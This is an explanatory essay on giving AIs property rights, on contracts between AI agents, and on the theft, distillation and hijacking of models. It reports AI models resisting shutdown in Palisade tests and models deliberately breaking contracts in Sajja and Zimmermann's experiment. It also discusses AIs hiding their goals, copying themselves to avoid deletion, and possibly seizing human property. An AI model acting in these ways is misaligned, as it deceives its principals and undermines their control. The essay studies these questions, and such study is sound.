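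Filan replied that strong AIs could wipe out the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, which no human conqueror can do with captured land. Assadi answered that the weak AIs could wreck their computers first, and that a huge model is a wasteful way to do simple, repetitive work, so the strong AIs would have to build new small models anyway. The first answer depends on how well the owners of data centres can protect them, and neither speaker had evidence on that. The second shows that small models will stay useful, but the strong AIs could still replace the present ones with new ones that had no savings and no memory of the seizure.

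### How much temptation restraint can withstand

The hazard rate puts a number on this fear. Suppose an AI receives an income of c a year, discounts the future at a rate r and faces a hazard of h0. Joining a robbery would bring a one-off gain G. It would also raise the AI's own hazard to h1, because other AIs would now treat it as a threat, or because respect for property had weakened generally. Holding back pays if

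G < c/(r + h0) − c/(r + h1).

Here r is net of growth, so an AI that discounts at 8% a year and whose income grows by 3% has an r of 5%. If c = 1, h0 = 1% and h1 = 5%, this AI's property is worth 16.7 years of income if it holds back and 10 years if it joins in, so it should refuse any robbery that brings less than 6.7 years of income. With r at 50%, the property is worth about two years of income either way, and the AI gains by joining any robbery that brings more than 0.14 years of income, or about seven weeks' worth.

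The argument weakens quickly as agents become impatient. Once r is much larger than the hazards, doubling r cuts the threshold by about three quarters. r can stay low even when growth is fast, as long as the AI's income grows almost as fast as the interest rate. But a high initial hazard weakens the argument as much as impatience does. If the AI already faces a 50% chance each year of deletion or robbery, an increase to 54% costs it only 0.12 years of income. Restraint is therefore easiest to sustain where property is already safe, and insecurity tends to cause more insecurity.

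The size of the prize matters as much as the fear. Alaska holds less than 1% of American wealth, so the other states have little to gain by taking it. Humans today own nearly everything. Suppose the AIs, acting together, could take all human property intact, and would then hold the loot at the new, higher hazard. If their own income is c and the humans' income is g, restraint pays as long as

c/(r + h0) > (c + g)/(r + h1),

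which means that the humans' share of all income has to be below (h1 − h0)/(r + h1). With the hazard rising from 1% to 5%, as before, the limits are:

| r, net of growth | Largest one-off gain an AI should refuse, in years of its income | Largest human share of income at which restraint pays |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19 | 57% |
| 5% | 6.7 | 40% |
| 20% | 0.76 | 16% |
| 50% | 0.14 | 7% |

AIs would have more reason to respect property if a robbery led to a destructive fight. If the fight destroyed a fifth of everything, the limit would rise from 40% to 52% for patient AIs and from 7% to 26% for the most impatient ones in the table. AIs would also have less to gain from a robbery as the human share of income shrank. If humans received only 1% of income and r was 5%, a 0.06 percentage point increase in the hazard would be enough to deter a robbery.

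These figures are for the AIs as a single bloc, and the incentives of an individual AI are different. One AI among thousands would get only a tiny share of the stolen property, but its decision to join would also have almost no effect on whether everyone else respects property, and most of the harm from that effect would fall on others. It has a selfish reason to hold back only if the other AIs can find out who took part and will turn on those who did. If it expects them to rob the humans anyway, it will face the higher hazard whatever it does and might as well take its share.

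Filan raised a related worry with Assadi on AXRP. Each AI might have only a small chance, say 0.5%, of grabbing something, but once one did, the rest would have less reason to hold back. If the chances are independent, there is a 39% chance that at least one of a hundred such AIs would grab something. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and suggested that AIs might police one another, since they would all lose if the system broke down.

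### AIs that own nothing

Under present law, c is zero for every AI, so the right-hand side of the restraint inequality is also zero and any gain is tempting. This is the main reason Assadi wants AIs to have property. On AXRP, Filan asked Assadi why a company would pay to build an AI that could keep its own wages. Assadi answered that the company could train the AI to hand over most of them, or that the law could give the company a stake in the AI's earnings. Either might work commercially, but an AI that gives up 90% of its income has only a tenth as much to lose as one that keeps it all.

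Matthew Barnett favours a similar policy in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024). He expects AI agents with goals of their own to appear before any AI is strong enough to seize power. If their owners can delete or retrain them at will, such agents have good reason to hide their goals or copy themselves onto computers their owners don't control. Barnett would let them own themselves, make contracts and hold property, while keeping some of the controls that safety researchers propose. An AI that wanted only paperclips could then earn money to buy them. If it stole instead, it would risk being switched off and getting no more paperclips.

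Steven Byrnes, replying to Barnett, compared giving AIs property to ending burglary by handing the burglars the money. An AI with property can get more paperclips than an AI without it, but an AI that has property and also cheats may get more still. Byrnes imagined an AI that would double its wealth, on average, if the people managing its contract died in a pandemic, and that starts one despite a 40% chance of being caught. Barnett answered that a society can write its laws so that most agents do better by obeying them, and that few would want to steal for its own sake.

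Property gives an AI something to lose, but that deters crime only if the AI is likely to be caught. If detection is certain, a patient AI should refuse to steal amounts up to 6.7 years of income. If the chance of detection is 40%, and secret theft leaves the thief's hazard unchanged, that limit falls to 2.7 years.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, make the most detailed case for these rights. They start with a game between two players, humans and AIs, in which the AIs have no rights. Each side can attack or ignore the other. An attack by humans includes shutting the AIs down or retraining them. The payoffs are only illustrative:

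| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the humans attack, the AIs get a payoff of 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by ignoring them. If the humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. The AIs therefore do better by attacking whatever the humans do, and the same is true for the humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side ends up with 1,000 when both could have had 3,000. Threatening to punish the AIs doesn't change their incentive to attack, because they already expect the humans to destroy them.

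A right not to be deleted would help less than it seems. In Salib and Goldstein's example, humans would still take most of the AIs' work, leaving the humans with 3,500 and the AIs with 1,500. Both sides would only narrowly prefer that to their alternatives. If a one-sided attack brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division could give the AIs the 1,000 they need to stay peaceful and the humans more than the 3,000 they get by leaving the AIs alone. The AIs would also suspect that humans meant to withdraw the right later, because humans lose something with every concession.

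Contracts create new value instead of dividing what already exists. If a seller who values some goods at 1 sells them for 3 to a buyer who values them at 6, the seller gains 2 and the buyer gains 3. Without a court to award damages, each would be tempted to cheat and the sale wouldn't happen. An AI also needs property rights, or somebody could confiscate what it earns. And it needs the right to sue over injuries, or people could dictate terms by threatening to destroy it.

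A contract not to attack would be worthless, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But Salib and Goldstein argue that courts can enforce thousands of small deals, such as trading computing time for a vaccine. If each deal has a payoff of 3 and an attack has a payoff of 5,000, the total payoff from trade exceeds that of an attack after 1,667 deals.

They ignore discounting and say that including it would in general only mean more deals were needed, which is not quite right. If each deal is worth over 0.06% less today than the one before it, the total never reaches 5,000, however many deals they make. With one deal a day, trade would beat attack only if the discount rate and the hazard together came to less than about 22% a year. With one deal a year, almost nobody would be patient enough. The result depends on how the gains from trade compare with the loot, and in an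 appendix with different payoffs, three rounds are enough for trade to beat attack.

Even when both sides would gain more from trade than from conflict, they may still attack each other, because a side that expects an attack does better to strike than to wait. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help each side expect peace. They would rather grant AIs rights too early than too late, because humans who can still force AIs to work would be giving up something valuable, which is more convincing than a promise.

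Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on humans having something to sell, and once they no longer own the land and machines, they have only their labour. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour may pay an accountant $300 to do her tax return, even if she could do it herself in half an hour, because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI that is short of chips might likewise hire people to save its chips for better uses. But if the AI is short of energy, which people also need to live, Salib and Goldstein expect it to gain by taking the energy and letting people starve.

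Assadi's argument holds even if human labour is worthless, but it requires many AIs that distrust one another. Salib and Goldstein's argument holds even if the AIs act as one, as long as trade with humans remains valuable. Neither argument shows that humans would be safe from a united group of AIs that needs nothing from them.

### Rules that would leave humans out

AIs would also stop respecting existing property rights if they could settle on another rule and would gain more than they lost by switching. Assadi considers three such rules: a single superintelligence owns everything, only AIs with superhuman powers of coordination can own anything, or only AIs can own anything.

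Assadi accepts that property rights would offer no protection against a single superintelligence, because an AI that could take everything by itself would not need anyone's trust. Assadi thinks this scenario is unlikely, putting the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 5–10%, and expects AIs to work alongside people for a long time because AIs' skills are so uneven. At the start of 2026, the best AIs beat most professional programmers at contest problems but struggled to book a flight. Some of those gaps have already narrowed, so the period of working together may be shorter than Assadi supposed.

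Another worry is that AIs might coordinate so well that they don't need property. Assadi replies with a point from bargaining theory, that even perfectly rational parties can fail to reach a deal if they have reasons to hide what they know or cannot commit to keeping it. AIs might inspect one another's code or jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces an agreement, but one party could hide a back door in the bot. Salib and Goldstein would still deny AIs the right to copy themselves freely, because many copies of one AI might cooperate too easily. A robbery would also take much less coordination than running an economy without property, because the AIs would have to agree only once, on the victims and on how to divide the loot.

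AIs might also coordinate well with one another and not bother with humans, much as humans do not bargain with ants. Assadi credits Katja Grace with the reply that people would happily hire ants to clean pipes if they could explain the job to them. Differences in sophistication also don't usually lead to robbery. Amazon uses contracts and software that a man selling ice cream on a beach would not understand, yet it doesn't take his ice cream. But both are subject to the same police and courts, which Amazon does not control, so the example is weak evidence of how AIs would behave if they ran the courts.

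On AXRP, Filan offered the counterexample that pigs show they don't want to die, and people kill them anyway, without worrying that AIs might one day follow the precedent. Assadi replied that animals don't respect such a rule themselves, and that most people have never considered how AIs might judge them, whereas AIs would know from the start that stronger AIs were coming.

The most serious alternative to general respect for property is a rule that only AIs can own it. Simon Lermen in effect predicts this rule by objecting that AIs could respect one another's property and ignore everyone else's. Any AI might become useless, so AIs have good reason to oppose a rule that the useless lose their property, but they have much less reason to oppose a rule that humans lose theirs, because an obsolete AI is still an AI. If AIs trusted that only humans would be robbed, taking human property would not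 put their own at greater risk, and they would have no selfish reason to hold back. Assadi answers that most divisions between groups don't lead to war, and that coalitions might well include both humans and AIs. Denying AIs any rights would make the division between humans and AIs more prominent, as slavery did with the division between groups in Haiti, whose first emperor ordered the killing of the French there in 1804.

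Assadi's historical cases give mixed support to this answer. In Assadi's telling, the Cherokee had taken up modern farming, as Thomas Jefferson's policy encouraged, and had treaties with the federal government. White settlers invaded their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson's administration sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi considers this unjust and also irrational, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and the wars against them grew costlier. But the mistrust spread among Native Americans, the group whose land was being taken. White Americans did not conclude that their own farms would be seized next, and for the most part those farms were not.

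Tasmania is the clearest case Assadi knows of in which one group took everything from another and gained by it. Tasmanians had been cut off from Australia for about 12,000 years and lost much of their technology. When Europeans arrived around 1800, they found no authorities to bargain with. They killed many Tasmanians in a brief colonial war and moved the survivors to a penal colony, where most died. Assadi concludes that the danger to humans would be greatest from a separate and far stronger society of AIs that appeared suddenly, and least from varied AIs that had grown up inside human institutions.

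Other conquerors took less. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule, and Assadi told AXRP that the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. The Mongols are said to have planned to kill the Chinese and turn their country into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, pointed out that living farmers could pay taxes. His argument depended on the farmers producing something, so it would not protect humans who lived entirely off their investments.

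### Losing property without a robbery

Humans could also lose most of what they own even if everyone followed the rules. Assadi described Jefferson's policy to AXRP as a half-forced sale in which tribes would receive ploughs and training and give up perhaps 90% of their land. Assadi called the plan economically rational, though not necessarily just. A theory that predicts this kind of restraint is therefore limited reassurance for the people whose property is at stake.

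Bargaining under threat can leave humans with a small share of resources even if no war occurs. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer to divide the whole peacefully. If the AIs instead had a 95% chance of winning, humans could expect only 4% from a war, and both sides would prefer any deal that left humans with between 4% and 24% to fighting. Byrnes, in the exchange with Barnett, calls such deals extortion and adds that the extortionist can always come back for more.

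The most orderly way to take property is through taxation. *Prefer Law to Values* mentions that natives of a democracy might fear many immigrants voting to overturn the law under which the natives prosper. AIs with votes could likewise overturn the law that protects human owners. Salib and Goldstein consider the reverse, where human governments tax AIs until their rights are worthless. They point out that few countries do this to foreign companies or to immigrants who can't vote, because it would destroy the business that makes these groups valuable to the country.

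That protects people whose work or investment would disappear if the tax were too high, but not landlords, because land stays where it is however heavily a government taxes it. A yearly tax on an asset's value lowers what the asset is worth to its owner exactly as a hazard does. With r at 5%, an annual tax of 45% leaves a tenth of the value.

Such a tax would probably frighten AIs much less than a robbery. Governments already tax property, and Assadi describes property in the high-tax Nordic countries as extremely secure. If AIs owned mostly chips and humans owned most of the land, the AIs could vote for a crushing land tax without fearing for themselves. A tax on all idle wealth would worry them more, because obsolete AIs living on their savings would have to pay it too. Human owners would therefore be safer if they held the same kinds of assets as AIs that expect to retire.

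### When restraint would be rational

A self-interested AI would gain from respecting human property only under fairly demanding conditions. It must own enough, and expect to keep it long enough, for a higher risk of loss to matter. No AI or alliance of AIs can be strong enough to do without the others, and the others must be able to identify a robber and be willing to act against it. They must also doubt that AIs that robbed humans would spare other AIs. Finally, what the robbers could take must be small compared with what they already have. Assadi is fairly optimistic about most of these conditions, but still told AXRP that the chance of something like human extinction or enslavement would be 5–10% if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't.

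The danger would probably peak partway through the transition. At first humans own nearly everything, but AIs are too weak to take it. Much later, the human share may be too small to be worth fighting over. In between, AIs might be able to win a fight while humans still received half of all income. If the AIs had an r of 5% and could take that half intact, they would gain from doing so unless it raised their own hazard from 1% to more than 7% a year.

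## How AI agents could make and enforce contracts

Even AIs with good reason to preserve the property system would sometimes be tempted to cheat one another, so they would need enforceable contracts. Suppose one AI agent hires another to check a year of invoices and pays half the fee in advance. The deal is safe if the buyer knows who the seller is, both understand the terms the same way, somebody can later show whether the seller did the work, and the seller would lose more than it gained by breaking the promise. Human traders get much of this security because each has one body, one name and one career. But an AI agent's owner can copy, alter or delete it, and nobody can reliably read its intentions from its weights.

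### What copying, deletion and opacity do to a contract

Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which links an agent's act to a human who can answer for it, from "thick" identification, which sorts many copies and helpers into separate agents with stable goals. Thin identification is enough to sue an owner, but a court needs thick identification for a penalty to change how the AI itself behaves.

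Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, no punishment will change Betty's behaviour. If each twin is happy as long as either of them prospers, Anna can give Betty her savings and then confess to everything. A court should treat the indifferent twins as two people and the devoted twins as one. Copies of an AI model could resemble either pair. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which some models resisted shutdown more often after reading that the computer held their only copy. They think this suggests that some models care about their copies, though the message may just have drawn attention to the shutdown.

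Deleting an AI agent removes the debtor and often the best witness. The remaining evidence is usually a log kept by the agent's owner, who has little reason to keep a good one if they might be liable.

AI agents that are fluent in ordinary language can easily read a contract, but no contract covers every situation. Hadfield and Koh point out that people fill the gaps with shared norms, which AI agents would have to learn. Because a model's weights don't show how it will behave, neither side can check in advance how the other will interpret a vague clause. A copy of an agent that starts without the original's memory may not know what the original promised.

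Copying agents also weakens penalties. A $10,000 deposit is more than enough to deter an agent from breaking a contract for a $100 gain. But if a thousand copies sign such contracts against the same deposit and all default together, they gain $100,000 and lose only $10,000. The deposit therefore has to grow with the number of contracts it backs, which requires someone to keep track of that number.

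### Who pays when the signer has gone

If an employee signs a contract for a company and then leaves, the company still owes what it promised. The same rule can cover an agent that its owner has switched off, or one of many copies working for the same owner. If the owner sells a copy, the contract has to state whether the duty goes with it, since nothing in the software determines this. Updates cause more trouble, because a developer may change how an agent behaves halfway through a contract, and the developer and the firm using the agent can then blame each other.

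A law article quoted in *Governing agentic AI* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, separates cases where one firm builds and uses the agent, where the builder and user are different but known, and where nobody can identify either. It argues that making the agent a legal person would not by itself solve the problem. Since Roman times, non-human legal persons, such as corporations, have acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question and replace, but an AI agent may have no such person behind it.

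Even when an AI agent's owner is known, the owner may escape liability. Hadfield and Koh note that courts rarely hold people responsible for harm they could neither foresee nor avoid, and that an employer is usually bound only by what an agent had real or apparent authority to do. An instruction such as "go make $1 million" leaves that authority very unclear. The problem is worse if an attacker has hijacked the agent and signs contracts in its owner's name.

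Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run, so that every contract has a debtor that remains even as individual AI agents come and go. Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and no contract would bind it without that certificate. Owners would have to register their names. An AI manager would hold the certificate and could give other AIs limited permissions, much as a company gives some staff a spending limit.

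Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to guard the certificate, because an AI with different goals could use it to spend the company's money. They also expect badly run A-corps to lose their money and disappear. But creditors would bear some of the losses in the meantime. An A-corp with $1,000 in the bank could still sign a contract worth $1 million, and a court judgment against it would recover little unless it had to hold a minimum amount of capital or insurance. In May 2026 Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to allow companies run entirely by AI agents, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026).

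### Promises written into code

Two AI agents might not need a court to enforce a contract if each could read the other's code. Suppose they trade only once. Each gains 3 if both deliver and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gains 5 and the other gets nothing. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so without enforcement both would cheat.

Now let each side submit a program to act for it, and let each program read the other's text first. One possible program, "Match", delivers if the other program's text is identical to its own and cheats otherwise. The table gives the payoff to the side that chooses the row:

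| | Other submits Match | Other always cheats | Other always delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Match** | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| **Always cheat** | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **Always deliver** | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Against Match, a trader gets 3 by submitting Match too and at most 1 with any other program. If both submit Match, neither can gain by switching, so both deliver, even without a court or future dealings to protect. Hadfield and Koh credit the idea, called program equilibrium, to a 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz. Two programs that always cheat are also in equilibrium, so the traders still have to agree on the program's text beforehand.

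Match is fragile, because one extra space in the other program makes it cheat. Later versions predict what the other program will do and act on that prediction. For example, a program could deliver unconditionally 5% of the time and otherwise simulate the other program and copy its choice. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one simulation delivers without simulating further, and then both deliver. A program that always cheats would average only 1.2 against such a program.

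Neural networks fit this scheme badly. A computer can quickly check whether two weight files are identical, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, memory and tools, and two firms on opposite sides of a deal will give their agents different instructions. When the agents differ, each side needs to know how the other's agent will act, and nobody can work that out by reading hundreds of billions of weights. Testing helps somewhat. An agent that stays honest in 1,000 simulated deals probably cheats in fewer than 0.3% of similar deals, but it may still cheat when it meets a cue that never came up in the tests. A firm that hands over its weights for testing also risks having the other side copy them.

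*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) suggests running agents on secure chips that can prove which code is running. This would stop an agent from showing one program and running another, but it wouldn't reveal what the agent's neural network would do.

The two sides could instead build a "treaty bot" of the kind Assadi discusses and let it hold their deposits. They would need to trust only that one system, which could be much simpler than either of them. If a short program can check the terms, the enforcer can be ordinary code that both sides read line by line. If it has to judge the quality of a legal brief, it will probably need a neural network, where a back door would be much harder to find. Even an honest enforcer can take only what it controls, and it is useless against a party that can switch off its computers. It also has no duties to outsiders, so AIs could use one to keep promises to one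 another while robbing humans.

### How often language models keep their word

Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, tested how language models negotiate and carry out contracts that nobody enforces. In the scenario, a customer wants regular deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup from a caterer, who buys the ingredients. In the harder settings, ingredient prices vary, some ingredients spoil and some never arrive. Only the caterer knows these risks. The two negotiate in ordinary language for up to 50 rounds, then carry out the contract over eleven weeks that alternate between payment and production. They cannot renegotiate during those weeks. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol played both roles and were told simply to maximise their own payoff.

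The models reached a deal in 159 of 162 negotiations. But only 77% of the contracts gave both sides at least a 95% chance of being able to meet the terms, and 15% left at least one side worse off than with no deal. The models did well when supplies were certain, but in one of the two most uncertain settings, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides. The models also left out clauses on what happens after a shortfall unless the instructions suggested them. A simple program that opened with a high demand and gradually lowered it got better results than the models did.

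To test separately whether the models would carry out contracts, Sajja and Zimmermann gave them 180 ready-made ones. In one test, the other party was a program that kept its promises until the model broke one. As customers, GPT-5.6-Sol agents broke the contract first in 90% of games, usually by withholding the final payment after receiving all the food. As caterers, Claude Opus 5 agents broke it first in 42% of games, GPT-5.6-Sol in 29% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16%. A program written to comply whenever it reasonably could failed to do so in about 3%.

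The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones, so difficult terms don't explain the breaches. A preliminary analysis of the models' written reasoning classed 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the caterers' breaches as deliberate. One Claude Opus 5 caterer delivered as agreed until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, then stopped.

The breaches were modestly profitable. GPT-5.6-Sol customers ended up about $22 better off per contract than the compliant program, or roughly $25 per broken contract. A deposit somewhat larger than $25, forfeited if the customer didn't pay, would have eliminated the average gain.

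The breach rate also fell, to between 3% and 13%, when the prompt forbade the models to break a contract first or told them that they would deal with the same party again. With these instructions, the caterers earned much less than the compliant program did, so an owner who cares only about profit may not want to give them. The experiment included no court, fine or public record, so it doesn't show how the models would behave if contracts were enforced.

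### Machines that copy themselves too often

Cheating is hardest to stop when it is too small to notice. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, model an economy in which such cheating is disastrous. People own a fixed supply of electricity and decide how much each machine gets. A machine wears out as it turns electricity into output. Its software sets aside the first h units of output for new machines with the same software, and people get the rest. The efficient machine has an h of exactly 1, so it replaces itself and the rest of its output goes to people.

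Suppose 100 machines share 100 units of electricity, and each makes one replacement and one unit of goods. A software error then creates a mutant that makes slightly more than one copy of itself. If buyers can't tell mutants from other machines, the mutant's descendants get as much electricity as any other machine and gradually displace the rest. As the machines multiply, each gets less electricity and produces less. If a machine with a third of a unit of electricity can make only its own replacement, the process ends with 300 machines that replace themselves and produce nothing for humans to consume.

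If buyers can recognise every version of the software, the efficient economy can survive. The market can set the price of mutants at zero, and a firm that owns one then gives it too little electricity to outgrow the others. Surprisingly, almost perfect information isn't enough. Suppose buyers can measure how many copies a machine makes to within 10%, and the likelihood of an error falls in a straight line to zero at that limit. They scrap all the offspring of any machine whose reading is too high to have come from an efficient one. A mutant that makes 10% too many copies gets caught half the time and dies out. But one that makes 1% too many gets caught only 0.5% of the time, so its descendants still increase by about 0.5% a generation.

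The disaster therefore depends on the assumption that small deviations can go undetected within the measurement error. The proof also requires the largest errors to be very rare. If all errors up to 10% were equally likely, buyers would catch the 1% mutant about 5% of the time and its line would die out. The theorem also doesn't establish how long the decline takes. A mutant whose numbers grow by 0.5% a generation takes about 140 generations to double. If the errors were ten times smaller, even the fastest-growing mutant would take about 14,000 generations.

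Registration could remove the key assumption, because a register can count the copies that buyers fail to measure. If new machines got electricity only after being registered along with their parents, a machine with too many offspring would stand out. Even noisy readings would be enough if the register recorded family lines. In the model each price depends on a single reading, but averaging readings from a thousand relatives would cancel out the errors and make a 1% excess obvious. A register would be less useful against an AI that favoured its own kind in other ways, such as by recommending its maker's products.

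Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) objects that rising costs would slow the machines' reproduction, and that people could offer the machines better contracts instead of only destroying the mutants they detect. The point about contracts seems stronger, because the model already includes scarce electricity, which stops the machines from multiplying only when nothing is left for people. The model also assumes that nobody can correct faulty software. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, argues that human planners can select for docile AIs even in a ruthless market, as people did with domestic animals, but accepts that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

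### Registers, deposits and reputations

Governments created legal identities for humans too. Hadfield and Koh note that the Qin state imposed surnames in the fourth century BCE so that it could tax and conscript people, and that in ancient Athens only registered citizens could own land or use the courts to enforce a contract. They suggest that AI agents may need similar registration, and perhaps licences for work in law, finance or critical infrastructure.

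Trade has also flourished without much help from the state. Hadfield and Koh point to the private institutions that medieval merchants built to record past behaviour and exclude cheats. On one account of the Champagne fairs, a merchant considering a deal with a stranger could ask a private judge whether the stranger had any unpaid judgments. The judge had no police force, but a merchant who refused to pay lost future business. Merchant guilds could also boycott a city whose ruler robbed their members, which gave merchants some protection against expropriation.

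AI agents could check such records much faster than merchants could, but agents could also escape a bad reputation more easily. Under Xu's proposal, agents would issue their own identities without a bank or government, build up a record on a blockchain and stake their reputation as collateral. An agent with a ruined reputation could then abandon its identity and create another for almost nothing. To prevent this, traders would have to distrust all newcomers or demand a deposit from them, which would burden honest newcomers too.

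The risk of deletion also makes an agent's reputation less valuable, just as the risk of theft makes other assets less valuable. A registered owner that outlives its agents has more to lose, so it makes sense to attach the reputation to the owner.

Somebody also has to keep records of how agents behave. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 47,379 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that individual agents had no lasting memory of their social dealings. Such agents would need to consult a record to punish a cheat they had met last month. Hadfield and Koh add that agents might erase or falsify their records, and that permanent records have drawbacks. One accidental breach could exclude a useful agent for ever, and buyers might favour a few agents with long histories.

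Escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the work is done, depends much less on reputation. In Xu's version, a program on a blockchain holds the buyer's payment and releases it when the seller supplies a cryptographic proof of completion. This would have stopped the customers in Sajja and Zimmermann's experiment from keeping the last payment. Xu's version works well for a calculation that a computer can verify, but no cryptographic proof can show that soup tastes good, so a contract for soup would still need a trusted inspector. Escrow also ties up money. At an interest rate of 100% a year, holding a payment for a month costs about 8% of its value.

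A compulsory register would reduce the risk that one trader cheats another by making all of these remedies work better. Its operator could count copies, link each one to an owner and require deposits. But the operator could also shut out a rival or freeze an honest agent's money. An intruder could do the same to everyone at once, so the register would add an aggregate risk.

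## How AI agents are copied, stolen and hijacked

Deposits, registers and reputations protect a trader only if the agent on the other side is working for its registered owner. An attacker can make the agent work for someone else, or copy whatever makes it valuable without interfering with it. These attacks leave their victims in very different positions, though news reports tend to call them all theft.

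### What the owner has left

| Loss | What happens | What the owner still has | Whether the owner can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | An intruder or insider copies the model file | The original file, but no longer the only copy | No, because the thief can make more copies |
| Distillation | A rival trains its own model on answers it gets through ordinary access | The file and a smaller lead | No, though the owner can close the rival's accounts |
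| Hijacking | An attacker makes the agent act for them under its owner's name and permissions | The file and an agent that the owner can't trust | Partly, by restarting a clean copy, but payments and signatures may stand |
| Theft of assets | The money or data that the agent controls goes elsewhere | A working agent with an empty account | Only if somebody freezes or returns the assets |

A developer can lose much of its profit when someone else can sell the same work. Suppose it sells an hour of its model's work for $4 and pays $1 for the computing. If a thief runs the same weights and undercuts it until the price falls to $2, the developer's profit drops from $3 an hour to $1, a loss of two thirds. If a rival's distilled imitation can do only the simpler half of the work, the price falls only for that half, and the developer loses one third of its profit.

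The damage from hijacking depends on the agent's permissions, not on what the model is worth. If an agent can spend $500 a day and its owner checks the accounts every evening, it can't lose much more than that, but an agent that can approve any withdrawal can lose everything in minutes. One attack may also lead to another. Hijacking an agent is an obvious way to steal the money it controls, and a thief with a copy of the weights can look for weaknesses without the developer seeing the attempts.

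All four losses would also harm an AI that held property itself, as Assadi and Barnett propose, but to different degrees. Distillation would lower its earnings, much as any new competitor would. Theft of its weights would also lower its earnings, and would give the thief copies of it, the danger Hanson called mind theft. If the thief took its memory too, the copies might have its passwords and could pose as the original. If the AI pays for its own computing, theft of its money could end its existence.

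Hijacking would probably be the worst of the four threats for an AI that owned itself, because the AI would have to detect the hijacking with the same judgement that the attacker had misled. A human owner can switch off a hijacked agent and start a clean copy. A self-owning AI would need someone else to have that power, and whoever had it could also take everything the AI owned.

### Stolen weights

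Theft of weights is hard to study because the victim may never notice it. A model's file size offers little protection. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which an ordinary one-gigabit office connection could transfer in a little over two hours.

In the best-known leak, somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA models online in March 2023, about a week after Meta had begun sharing them with approved researchers. The copies soon spread too widely for Meta to remove. Better defences on Meta's own computers wouldn't have prevented the leak, because it came through recipients Meta had trusted with the weights.

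The distillation campaigns of the past two years are weak, indirect evidence that the weights of the leading American models have been harder to get. A company that already had the weights would have little reason to open thousands of false accounts and collect the model's answers a few hundred at a time. But a company might distil one developer's model and steal another's, and a government that had stolen weights would want to keep quiet about it. Distillation also works only on models that customers can use, so a rival that wanted an unreleased model would still have to steal it.

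### Distillation through ordinary accounts

A company can distil a competitor's model by signing up as a customer, asking it a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this to its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The questions focused on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, which Anthropic regards as Claude's most distinctive abilities.

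Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A developer can therefore start to lose its exclusive hold on a new ability within a day of launch, although the rival still has to train and release its own model before it can win customers.

The evidence comes mainly from Anthropic. It identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and the infrastructure they used, and says that in some cases other firms saw the same activity on their own platforms. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Anthropic also has a stake, since it uses the case to support American limits on chip exports.

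In September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. According to the agencies, the six had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million. They say it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

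Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials had defended distillation in talks that July, calling it a standard technique. Anthropic and the agencies accept this, and AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. The dispute is about permission, as Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China and says the accounts broke its terms of service and regional restrictions.

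These campaigns are better described as breach of contract than as theft. Nobody took a file, and the American developers probably earned fees from much of the traffic, since the agencies say that the Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk. The developers lost part of their lead, as they would to any competitor who caught up. But the campaigns are still evidence of insecurity, because the developers couldn't enforce their contract. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it, and a single reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

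How much the Chinese companies gained is much less certain. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and say it makes training much faster and cheaper. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so a few billion would be a tiny share of the total. They may still matter a lot, because a model learns far more from worked solutions to hard problems than from the same amount of ordinary web text.

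Claude worked as Anthropic intended when it answered its customers' questions. The failure was that Anthropic didn't know who those customers were.

### Agents that obey the wrong person

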